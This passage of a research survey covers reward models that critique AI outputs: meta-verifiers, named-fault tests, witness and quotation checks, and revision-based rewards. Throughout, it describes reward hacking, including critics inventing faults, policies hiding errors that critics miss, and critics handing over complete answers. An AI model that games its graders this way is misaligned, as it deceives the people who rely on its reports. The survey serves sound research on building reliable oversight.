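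Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23 per cent of the verdicts for which the Gemma version of AdaGuard used it, and changed about 17 per cent from right to wrong. For a version based on Nvidia's Nemotron, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Verdicts with and without reasoning therefore differed in roughly four cases out of ten, but the net gain in accuracy was only 6 points for the Gemma version and 2 for the Nemotron version.

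These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning changed the verdicts. The verdict without reasoning is a separate random sample, and two samples can differ even when the critic works in the same way both times. AdaGuard also reasons only about cases it classifies as difficult, where its verdicts are likely to be least stable. Comparing pairs of verdicts both given without reasoning would show how much of the change is due to chance.

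Reasoning made no measurable difference to many other verdicts. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed both the comparison and the quality rating from the reward, AdaGuard soon reasoned about almost every rule. With both in place, it reasoned about 37 per cent of them and was just as accurate. A developer who required a critique for every verdict would therefore get many critiques that did not improve the verdict.

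Even when reasoning changes a verdict, this comparison can't show which of the stated reasons was responsible, or whether the critic just benefited from generating more text before answering. To test a particular reason, a researcher has to change the fault that reason refers to in the output and leave everything else the same.

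## Checking each claim in a critique

A developer can check whether a stated fault exists before asking whether it drove the verdict. If no human mentioned the fault, comparing the critique with human reasons can't show whether it is real. The developer can instead give the critique to a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether each named fault is real and supports the verdict. The developer can also require the critic to supply something testable with each claim, such as a counterexample or a quotation.

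### Invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. The critic sees no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or leaves out details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. To get labels, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. If the mathematicians' score is s and the critic's is s′, the critic's reward is

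format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Like the agreement reward, this formula doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. When a proof is flawed, the critic has to report some fault to justify a low score, but it can earn the full reward by inventing one.

### Rating the critique as well as the score

Shao and colleagues therefore asked mathematicians to rate the critiques themselves, and trained a meta-verifier to reproduce the ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it names are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If every named fault is real, or the critique names none, it gets 1, with a reduction to 0.5 for inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit the critique's own findings. The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the whole proof. The critic's new reward is

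format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The table applies this to a proof that deserves 0.5 because it leaves out one case.

| Critique | Reward for the score alone | Meta-verifier's rating | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing case, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the missing case and an invented fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fault, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
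| Names no fault, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which require it to accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Before the combined reward, when a proof seemed flawed but the critic couldn't find the flaw, inventing one earned a higher reward than passing the proof. The combined reward reverses this, which could have made the critic more lenient, but its scores for held-out proofs stayed as accurate as before.

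The average quality score of its critiques on those proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier produced both this score and the training reward, so the increase shows that the critic learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly. Ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence that the critiques contained fewer invented faults. Shao and colleagues also trained the improved critic on the mathematicians' ratings of critiques, so that one network could both critique proofs and check critiques. This avoids the need for a second model but carries the same risk of shared mistakes as a policy that grades its own answers.

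### A policy that assesses its own proof

The finished critic then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the critic easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

R = format × (0.76 × critic's score for the proof + 0.24 × score reward × meta-verifier's rating)

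The score reward now compares the policy's score for its own proof with the critic's score, and the meta-verifier rates the policy's self-assessment. If the self-assessment names only real faults, the rewards are as follows:

| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No faults, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Names the fault, 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, 1 | 0.50 |
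| 0 | Names the faults, 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No faults, 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fatal error is worth 0.24 in reward, and repairing it is worth up to 0.76 more. This gives the policy an incentive to look for faults before it finishes and to report any it can't fix.

This works only as well as the critic does. Suppose a proof has a small gap that the policy detects but the critic misses, so the critic scores the proof 1. If the policy reports the gap and gives itself 0.5, its reward is at most 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88. If it omits the gap and gives itself 1, its reward is 1. Training then favours leaving out the faults that the critic misses.

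In 2025 the finished model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians marked the proofs.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
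2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives m assessments. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Repeating the critique helps with faults that the critic sometimes detects. If each critique has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only about once in 850 cases (0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0012). But if the critic never detects that kind of fault, the proof gets a label of 1 however many critiques it generates. The next critic then trains on that label and learns to label such proofs as correct.

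In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, which suggests they are reliable for the average proof. But if all the critiques made the same error, the experts would find it only if they searched the accepted proofs themselves.

### A meta-verifier with an answer key

A meta-verifier's task is easier if it can see an expert's findings. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems and had mathematicians analyse each one in full, marking the first fatal error and any smaller, repairable errors. A meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each critic's verdict, the errors it located and its reasons with the mathematicians' notes. Its judgements matched human assessments 96.7 per cent of the time.

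Counting only the verdicts made the critics look much better than they were. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent for reasons that the meta-verifier accepted. About a quarter of its correct rejections had inadequate reasons. Across the 11 models that Kong and colleagues tested, the share of invalid proofs counted as correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the reasons were also checked.

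The meta-verifier's score then served as the reward for training a 35-billion-parameter critic with GRPO. The table shows the critic's verdicts on 94 held-out proofs as further steps were added.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
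| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, though the second and third rows differ by only a few of the 94 proofs. The mix of examples had a larger effect. The extra labelled proofs were mostly invalid, and the critic became too ready to reject. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the mathematicians' suggestions, and added the repaired versions as valid examples.

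### Replacing the explanation with a marked region

In images, a critic can point to a fault instead of describing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained critics to decide whether a picture matches its prompt and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the part that is wrong. If the prompt asks for three red boats under a bridge and one boat is blue, the box should enclose the blue boat. A simple rule computes the reward from the overlap with a known correct box:

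overlap score = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

If the two boxes are the same size and the critic's is too far left by half its width, the score is one third. A box that covers the whole picture scores badly because it enlarges the denominator, which is the total area the two boxes cover.

For comparison, the researchers trained other critics to write explanations and had a language model decide whether each one meant the same as a reference explanation. The two methods produced almost equally accurate critics. On ViVerBench, a test of visual verdicts, one base model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, and the other scored 0.671 and 0.670. Computing a reward took 0.021 milliseconds with boxes and 20.2 with explanations, and each training step was about a fifth faster with boxes.

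Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that boxes prevent reward hacking at its source. Boxes remove one opportunity for it, since the critic can't write a persuasive explanation to fool a grader. But a box gives only the location of a fault, so a critic could mark the blue boat because it misjudged the boat as too small and still receive full credit. The method also needs a correct box for every flawed training image.

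The same experiments suggest a drawback to multiplying rewards, as Shao and colleagues did. If the box earns a reward only when the verdict is right, a critic with poor verdicts seldom learns where the faults are. For a critic whose verdict is right with probability p, the expected learning signal from its boxes shrinks to about p times its full size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead trained the verdict and the box as separate tasks, which raised the two critics' scores to 0.668 and 0.680, a small but consistent gain over the multiplied reward. But separate tasks don't tie a critic's verdict to its reasons, while the multiplied reward at least withholds credit from a critique whose score is wrong.

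### Requiring every pass to accept

A critic may find a fault on one reading and miss it on the next. Kong and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if eight independent passes of their critic all accept it. When DeepSeekMath-V2 searched for proofs of contest problems, it stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof cut the share of invalid proofs that Kong and colleagues' critic accepted from 23 to 15 per cent, and the share of valid ones from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent. If the passes had made errors independently, the probability of all eight accepting a proof would have been 0.23⁸, or less than one in 100,000, for an invalid proof and 0.814⁸, or 19 per cent, for a valid one.

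The eight passes evidently agree on most proofs, including those they get wrong. As a result, the rule loses few valid proofs but removes only about a third of the false positives. A policy that finds an error all eight passes miss can exploit that error just as it could with a single critic.

Requiring every reading to accept a proof also makes an overly strict critic reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs in single readings, 94 of them because it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a serious error. If a critic objects to such things in a tenth of its readings, eight readings will all accept the proof only 43 per cent of the time.

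### Testing one named fault

Sometimes a program or a reference source can test whether a fault is real, instead of a meta-verifier judging it. In *RLAC* (2025), a policy writes a text or a program, the critic names one possible fault, and an external validator tests for it. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. For the bridge summary, the critic might flag the opening year as wrong, and the validator would look it up.

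The method starts from the idea that a good output must meet every requirement. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if output y meets requirement c for prompt x, and 0 if it doesn't. The product of these values over all requirements is the same as the smallest of them, so a single failure is enough to make it 0. A critic that always names a failed requirement, if there is one, makes it unnecessary to test the rest. The training objective is therefore

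max over policies, min over critics, of E[R(x, y, c)]

where c is the requirement that the critic chooses. The policy tries to leave nothing for the critic to find, and the critic tries to find whatever is left.

The researchers first trained policies to write short biographies. The validator checked whether the fact the critic named appeared in the biography and whether it agreed with Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies, an 8-billion-parameter policy got 88.9 per cent of its facts right, compared with 65.3 per cent before training. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7 per cent and took about 439,000 validator calls instead of 77,000. A scalar reward model without a validator reached 72.3 per cent.

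For code, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. The policy trained this way averaged 56.6 per cent on five groups of benchmarks, slightly above the 55.9 per cent of a policy trained on the full set of tests. Its training took 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. Most of that reduction came from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but the critic's choice of tests also cut the number of runs per problem by a factor of nearly four.

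The validator matters to training. When the researchers replaced its rulings with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. Later in the ordinary runs, about 60 per cent of the facts the critic flagged were correct. Without a validator, the policy would have lost reward for all of them.

Training the critic alongside the policy also mattered. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of facts right than one trained with an updated critic, 82.5 per cent against 81.7, but it did so by writing less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the updated critic and 19.6 before training. By then, 81 per cent of the frozen critic's claims of error were false. In the code experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent within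 three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39 per cent.

### Witnesses and quotations

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require each critique to include a witness, which is evidence that proves an error and that a reader can check by looking at only a small part of the answer. Suppose an answer relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A witness is n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A reader can see that the claim is false by checking this arithmetic, however long the rest of the answer is.

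A domain is "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers have witnesses. In code, a witness can be a failing test case. In mathematics, it can be a counterexample, faulty algebra or a contradiction between steps. A false date in the bridge summary has a witness in the article sentence that gives the right date, but a complaint that the summary is dull has none. Marro and colleagues also allow a critic to object that an answer is too obscure to check, if the critic identifies the specific gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim without a justification.

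The study used the method to compare eight models on 352 maths questions that the models had written for one another. When a model objected to an answer, the two sides could debate the objection before other models ruled on it, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed. The study didn't train a policy on the rulings, so it doesn't show how well witnesses would work against a policy that had learned to hide errors where the witness is hard to check.

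A quotation from a text can refute a complaint about it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, checked criticisms that human reviewers had made of papers at a machine-learning conference. A language model could refute a criticism only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper. A program then checked whether the words were there and downgraded the model's verdict if they weren't. The same check would work on a critic that complains that a summary leaves out a bridge's designer, since a quotation from the summary that names the designer would refute the complaint.

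The papers refuted 18.2 per cent of 5,527 concrete criticisms. This figure may be too high, because the researchers had only the final versions of the papers. Most of the refuted criticisms were about missing content, which the authors may have added after the review. To test the checker, the researchers turned 25 sentences from one paper into complaints that their content was missing, and had it check each complaint against that paper and an unrelated one. The checker was right in 48 of 50 cases.

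The program only verifies that the quoted words exist, and the language model still judges whether they contradict the criticism. It is also easier to refute a criticism with quotations than to confirm one. To confirm that something was missing, the checker had to search for it under at least three terms. It had no way to confirm that a proof step was invalid or a table entry was wrong, so valid criticisms of that kind remained unresolved.

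### Why a named fault is easier to check than to find

A critic must accept every step of a 50-step proof to approve it. If it wrongly objects to a sound step 2 per cent of the time, it will object to 64 per cent of perfectly valid proofs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A checker with the same error rate that examines only one named step will be wrong 2 per cent of the time. It can also spend all its effort on that step.

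In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on two judging tasks. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to research-level maths problems and 0.90 when it judged whether a specific proposed error was real and serious.

They built a two-stage critic, OSVerify, on this result. The first stage repeatedly splits a solution into parts and looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part. It deliberately proposes too many. The second stage reads the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error. If p(e) is the share of those judgements that call error e substantial, the score for the solution is

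rejection score = max over e of p(e)

and the critic rejects the solution if this exceeds a threshold. Taking the maximum reflects the fact that one serious error is enough to sink a proof. It also means that each additional proposal is another chance to reject a valid solution by mistake, which is why the second stage has to be reliable.

The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5 per cent of valid ones. In the first method, the model judged the whole solution 16 times and the researchers counted its votes.

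| Test set | Votes on the whole solution | Two stages | Two stages, second one trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test problems, which inflates both approaches' results. The two-stage approach also uses more computation per solution, but it still did better on the research-level problems when both approaches had the same number of tokens. With stronger models in both roles, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

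A weak model seems able to check a strong critic's claims because checking a flaw is easier than finding one. When Marro and colleagues replaced their human adjudicators with GPT-3.5, by far the worst of the eight models at answering the questions, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But a ranking averages over many rulings, so it can stay the same even if a fair number of them are wrong. A policy could find those wrong rulings during training.

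### What checks the meta-verifier

If a critic needs a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier presumably needs a checker too. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls such a chain "trust recursion" and discusses where it can end. A chain can end in a calculation that settles the question, as when software solves an equation and compares the solutions. It can also end in a definition or an agreed standard, as measurements of length end in the definition of the metre. No single end point works for everything. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that no program can decide every question about how other programs behave.

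By this test, the chain in *RLAC* ends with Wikipedia for biographies and with running the program for code. The chain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* ends with mathematicians' ratings of critiques, but only for the kinds of critique they rated. As the policy and critic change, the meta-verifier has to judge faults unlike any in its training data, and the reward doesn't show when it starts to misjudge them.

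Essays and advice have few such end points, so developers can only compare the checker with other judges. In *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026), the researchers gave their judge answers of known quality: reference answers, which should pass, and fluent answers to a different question and vague templates, which should fail. A stronger model from another developer judged the same cases, and a third model settled the disagreements without being shown which judge had given which verdict. On criteria that deduct points for specific mistakes, the judge wrongly deducted points from 39 per cent of clean answers, mainly because it treated omissions as errors. The researchers then gave these criteria little weight in the reward.

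A second reader can pick up a mistake from the first. Elasky and colleagues examined cases in which a second model approved a wrong answer. In 85 to 100 per cent of them, the second model had adopted the first model's account of the problem and checked the answer against that account instead of the problem. A meta-verifier that reads the critique before the proof could go wrong in the same way.

Small audits also leave accuracy uncertain. In Liu, Guo and colleagues' test, 48 of 50 rulings were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87 to 99 per cent. A critic in training would have many chances to find the cases where the rulings are wrong.

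### Faults that the critic missed

Every method in this section starts from the faults the critic names. A critique that names one real error in a proof with four gets full marks from DeepSeek's meta-verifier, as long as the score it gives the proof is right. A critique that names no errors gets full marks for its reasons whatever the proof contains, and loses reward only if its score differs from the label. In *RLAC*, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic names a correct fact, even when the next sentence is false. Marro and colleagues point out that a confirmed witness proves an answer is wrong, but the lack of one shows only that the answer survived scrutiny.

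Some answers in their own data were wrong even though no critic had disproved them. They compared pairs of answers to the same question that had both gone undisproved. In 4.2 per cent of 3,779 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The share was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs of the strongest models. The true share of pairs with a wrong answer may be higher, because two answers that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

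A better checker can't catch errors that are never proposed to it. On Hard2Verify, training the second stage of OSVerify brought no improvement, because the untrained version already rejected nearly every invalid solution for which the first stage had proposed a real error. Further improvement would have required the first stage to find more errors.

Strong models miss many errors in proofs. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, almost nine in ten of which contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. It made relatively few of these errors in its own proofs, so a critic's skill at a task is only a rough guide to what it will notice in someone else's work.

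Human reviewers miss even more. Liu, Guo and colleagues estimated how many distinct issues a pool of reviewers would eventually raise about a paper, using a method that ecologists developed to count species they haven't yet seen. If m reviewers raise S issues between them, and f₁ of those come from exactly one reviewer and f₂ from exactly two, the estimated total is

S + ((m − 1)/m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

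By this estimate, a single reviewer raised about 6 per cent of the issues, and all of a paper's reviewers together raised 31 per cent. Some of those issues would be mistaken, since reviewers also made criticisms that the papers refuted.

A developer could apply the same formula to repeated critiques of one output, after removing any invented faults. If eight critiques list ten different real faults, with six appearing in only one critique and two appearing in exactly two, the formula adds 0.875 × 30/6, or about four faults missing from all eight critiques. This estimate includes only faults that the same critic would find in further critiques. To measure faults that the critic can't recognise, the developer needs outputs whose faults are already known, such as the code into which contractors inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues.

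## Testing a critique by the revision it leads to

Researchers can test a critique by looking at what happens when a model acts on it, instead of checking each claim. In this revision test, a model writes an output, a critic critiques it, and a reviser (usually the original model) rewrites the output given the critique. The revised output is then checked independently. If a critique of the bridge summary points out the false opening year and the revised summary gives the right one, the critique passes.

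The test needs no expert ratings of critiques, only an answer key, unit tests or another way to check outputs. For essays the checker is usually another model, but it should not be the critic itself, which would probably repeat its own mistakes. (Asking the same critic again serves a different purpose, which is to find out what its verdict depends on.)

### Evaluating critics by corrected answers

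Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, built a benchmark on the revision test because they doubted that a correct verdict indicates a good critique. They had people rate critiques from an earlier benchmark that assumed it does. The raters gave a high rating to 68 per cent of the critiques with correct verdicts, compared with 78 per cent of those with wrong verdicts.

In RealCritic, a model is given a question and a solution, and writes a critique and a corrected solution in one response. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. About half of the 2,093 original solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50 per cent. The six models tested averaged between 55.1 per cent (GPT-4o) and 65.6 per cent (OpenAI's o1-mini). They corrected many wrong solutions but also made some correct ones wrong. On the GPQA science questions,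 Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8 per cent, far below what it would have scored by leaving every solution unchanged.

Five of the six models became less accurate when they critiqued and corrected their own answers. The sixth, o1-mini, gained 3.3 points. It improved most on two question sets where its first answers had scored far below every other model's, so a problem with those answers, such as their format, may explain part of the gain.

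Because the same model writes the critique and the correction, it can ignore the solution it was given and answer the question from scratch. Tang, Li and colleagues adjusted their prompt and checked the responses to limit this shortcut. The shortcut would often have raised scores, since four of the six models scored higher on average when they answered the questions directly than when they critiqued and corrected other models' solutions.

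### Rewarding critics for better revisions

The revision test can also supply the reward for training a critic. CTRL, a 2025 system for code, first fine-tunes a critic on critiques written using the results of running the code. It then trains the critic with GRPO, rewarding it when a frozen model's revised program is correct.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RCO, a method for tasks without an answer key. The reviser writes five revisions for each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order. A comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critic's reward, called critique utility, is the average of the ten scores. For example, a critique with six wins, two ties and two losses gets a reward of 0.7.

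Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter critic's average utility from 70.8 to 81.1 per cent, with GPT-4 judging the revisions. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves raised utility only to 72.3 per cent, so the critiques that looked better to a judge were often no more useful to the reviser.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found a similar gap between verdicts and usefulness. Fine-tuning improved their critic's verdict accuracy on competition maths from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent. But the policy's accuracy after revision was 15.0 per cent, compared with 14.5 before the critic was fine-tuned and 14.4 with no critic. The critiques often located an error without giving specific advice on how to fix it. The researchers therefore used the reward

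reward = verdict score + λ × share of revisions that are correct

where the verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second term counts only when the critic rightly rejects a wrong solution, so the critic can't earn it by leaving a right solution alone.

Training began with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, to save computation. After 600 steps, the policy's accuracy after revision was 18.5 per cent. Another 300 steps with λ = 1 raised it to 21.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent after another 300 steps with λ = 0. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding verdicts. This makes sense because the policy revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. A critic with better verdicts makes the policy retry more wrong solutions and fewer right ones, even if its advice is no better.

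### Useful advice with poor verdicts

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding revisions alone doesn't make a critic's verdicts accurate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school maths with three different rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the revised answer's score minus the original's
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

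With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative, so the policy kept its right answers but corrected few wrong ones. With the third, the critic became too aggressive, and the policy changed too many right answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

The incentives help explain this. Suppose an objection leads the policy to fix a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and to spoil a right one 50 per cent of the time, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. If the reward is 1 for any right revision, objecting adds 0.3(1 − p) to the expected reward and subtracts 0.5p, so it raises the expected reward only when p is below 0.375. If keeping a right answer earns 0.2 while fixing a wrong one still earns 1, the loss shrinks to 0.1p and objecting raises the expected reward whenever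 p is below 0.75. Subtracting the original answer's score doesn't change these thresholds, because that score is the same whatever the critic writes. None of these rewards depends directly on the verdict, so a critic is not penalised for calling a right answer wrong if the policy ignores the objection.

Xi and colleagues therefore train their critic in two stages of 500 steps each. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revisions, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for moving too far from its state at the end of the first stage. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models.

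| Critic | MATH, verdict accuracy | MATH, accuracy after revision | GSM8K, verdict accuracy | GSM8K, accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% | – | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned only | 67.6% | 51.8% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% |

In tests with the smaller model on MATH, removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy from 82.8 to 77.7 per cent and accuracy after revision from 48.6 to 47.3 per cent. Skipping the first stage lowered verdict accuracy less, to 79.7 per cent, so rewarding verdicts throughout seems to matter more than having a separate stage for them. Learning to judge also seems to have improved the critic's advice. When an answer key decided which answers needed revising, the Critique-RL critic still led to better revisions than the other critics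 did.

### Revisions that needed no critique

A reviser that rereads an article may find a false date without help. To measure what a critique contributes, researchers also need to tell the same reviser to revise the article without one.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a writing benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model revised the same first responses, which averaged 72.33 points, using different kinds of feedback.

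| Feedback given to the reviser | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different response | 0.55 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| Trained critic's critique of this response | 2.78 |

Revising without a critique produced about a third of the trained critic's apparent benefit and about two thirds of the untrained critic's. A critique that the trained critic wrote for a different response has the same style but the wrong content. It gave a poor result, which suggests that the content of the matched critique mattered.

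In RCO's results, the same control, revision without a critic, scored 72.6 per cent. Critiques from the untrained 7-billion-parameter critic had a utility of 70.8 per cent, so they added nothing on average. Critiques from the trained critic scored 81.1 per cent, better than both. Unaided revision is not always this effective. In the maths experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, telling the policy only that its answer was wrong fixed about 2 per cent of failures.

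### Letting a program grade the revision

Critiques can also make an output worse than an unaided revision would. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had two open models revise 1,080 of their own responses to prompts with checkable constraints. When told only to revise, the models fixed 98 violated constraints and broke 56 that had been met, which raised the pass rate by 2.5 percentage points. When given reports from a judge that had seen the response but not the original instructions, they fixed 90 and broke 331, and the pass rate fell by 14.5 points. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331 constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else.

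Judging a response without its instructions is an unusually severe handicap, but hiding only the constraints from the judge did nearly as much damage. The pass rate rose by 3.8 points when the judge saw the full instructions, and by 5.9 points when the models received an exact list of the failed constraints.

Kumar and colleagues used a program to check the constraints because a model grading the revisions might share the first judge's errors. Suppose a judge miscounts a 49-word summary as 53 words and tells the reviser to shorten it. If the reviser cuts a correct detail, a second judge that miscounts in the same way will rate the worse summary as an improvement. RCO and the writing experiments by Kim and colleagues run this risk because both use models to assess revisions. A program avoids this risk, but only for requirements that a program can check.

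The program also showed that a successful revision is weak evidence of a sound critique. In a further experiment on 300 responses, the judge saw the instructions and wrote its reports in free text. It wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the constraints that the responses already met. Revision still raised the pass rate by 5.9 points, the same gain as when those responses were revised without a critique.

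### Critics that supply the answer

A revision can succeed because the critic wrote the answer and the reviser copied it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) reports this from the development of Caddie, a method for training critics that advise an agent partway through a task. The agent stays frozen, and the critic's reward is the share of the agent's attempts that succeed after the advice.

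A Caddie critic raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It also helped agents it had not trained with, including the much larger Kimi K3, which improved from 38.6 to 51.0 per cent. But when the researchers trained a critic on maths problems, after a few hundred steps it increasingly wrote out solutions that the agent could follow directly.

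The reward favours this behaviour. If the agent always copies a complete and correct solution, that critique earns a reward of 1. Another critique of the same attempt, with reward Rᵢ, has an advantage that is lower by

(1 − Rᵢ) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If general advice leads to success 60 per cent of the time and σ is 0.3, the complete solution's advantage is 1.33 higher. No advice can do better, because 1 is the maximum reward. Caddie's instructions tell the critic not to complete the task itself, but the reward doesn't penalise it for doing so.

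In this situation the revision test measures how well the critic solves the problem. A critic could complain about a nonexistent spelling mistake in the bridge summary, attach a perfect summary, and pass the test when the reviser copies it. Tang, Xiang and colleagues screened their fine-tuning data for critiques that gave away the solution, but their reinforcement learning reward doesn't penalize such critiques. Copying is harder when the agent still has to search for information or act in an environment, but Polezhaev and colleagues note that tool use alone doesn't rule out copying.

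Another version subtracts the agent's success rate without a critique from each reward, instead of the group average. This doesn't discourage copied solutions, because the same number is subtracted for every critique of a given attempt, and the critique that leads to the most successes still gets the highest reward. In a small test on 20 tasks, this version improved faster at first but later fell behind. A no-critique control is still useful for measuring how much a critic helps.

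### Improvements unrelated to the named fault

Suppose a critic marks the bridge summary as too long, and the reviser corrects the date in the summary but doesn't shorten it. An outside judge will prefer the revised summary, and the critic will get credit for an improvement unrelated to its critique.

Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAIScore to prevent this. A judge model reads the instruction, the original response, the critique and the revision. It first scores four things: whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, whether the response improved in the way the critique called for, and whether everything still fits the original instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. No formula connects the overall score to the other four, so the judge could still give a high reward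 for an unrelated improvement.

On the writing benchmark, revising improved scores by an average of 2.78 points when the critic was trained with TAIScore, 2.11 when it was rewarded only for better revisions, and 1.90 when it was rewarded only for the quality of its critiques. The TAIScore critic's advantage was smaller after the researchers trained the policy to prefer its revisions to its first responses. The policy then scored 75.96 with the TAIScore critic, 75.63 with the critic rewarded for revisions, and 75.18 with the one rewarded for critiques. Continuing to update the critic as the policy changed raised the score to 76.72.

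The TAIScore judge was gpt-oss-120b. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the critiques and revisions, it picked the same critique as the best of four for 89.5 per cent of prompts. The reward is therefore not specific to one judge. However, both judges read the critique before scoring the revision, so a persuasive false critique could mislead both.

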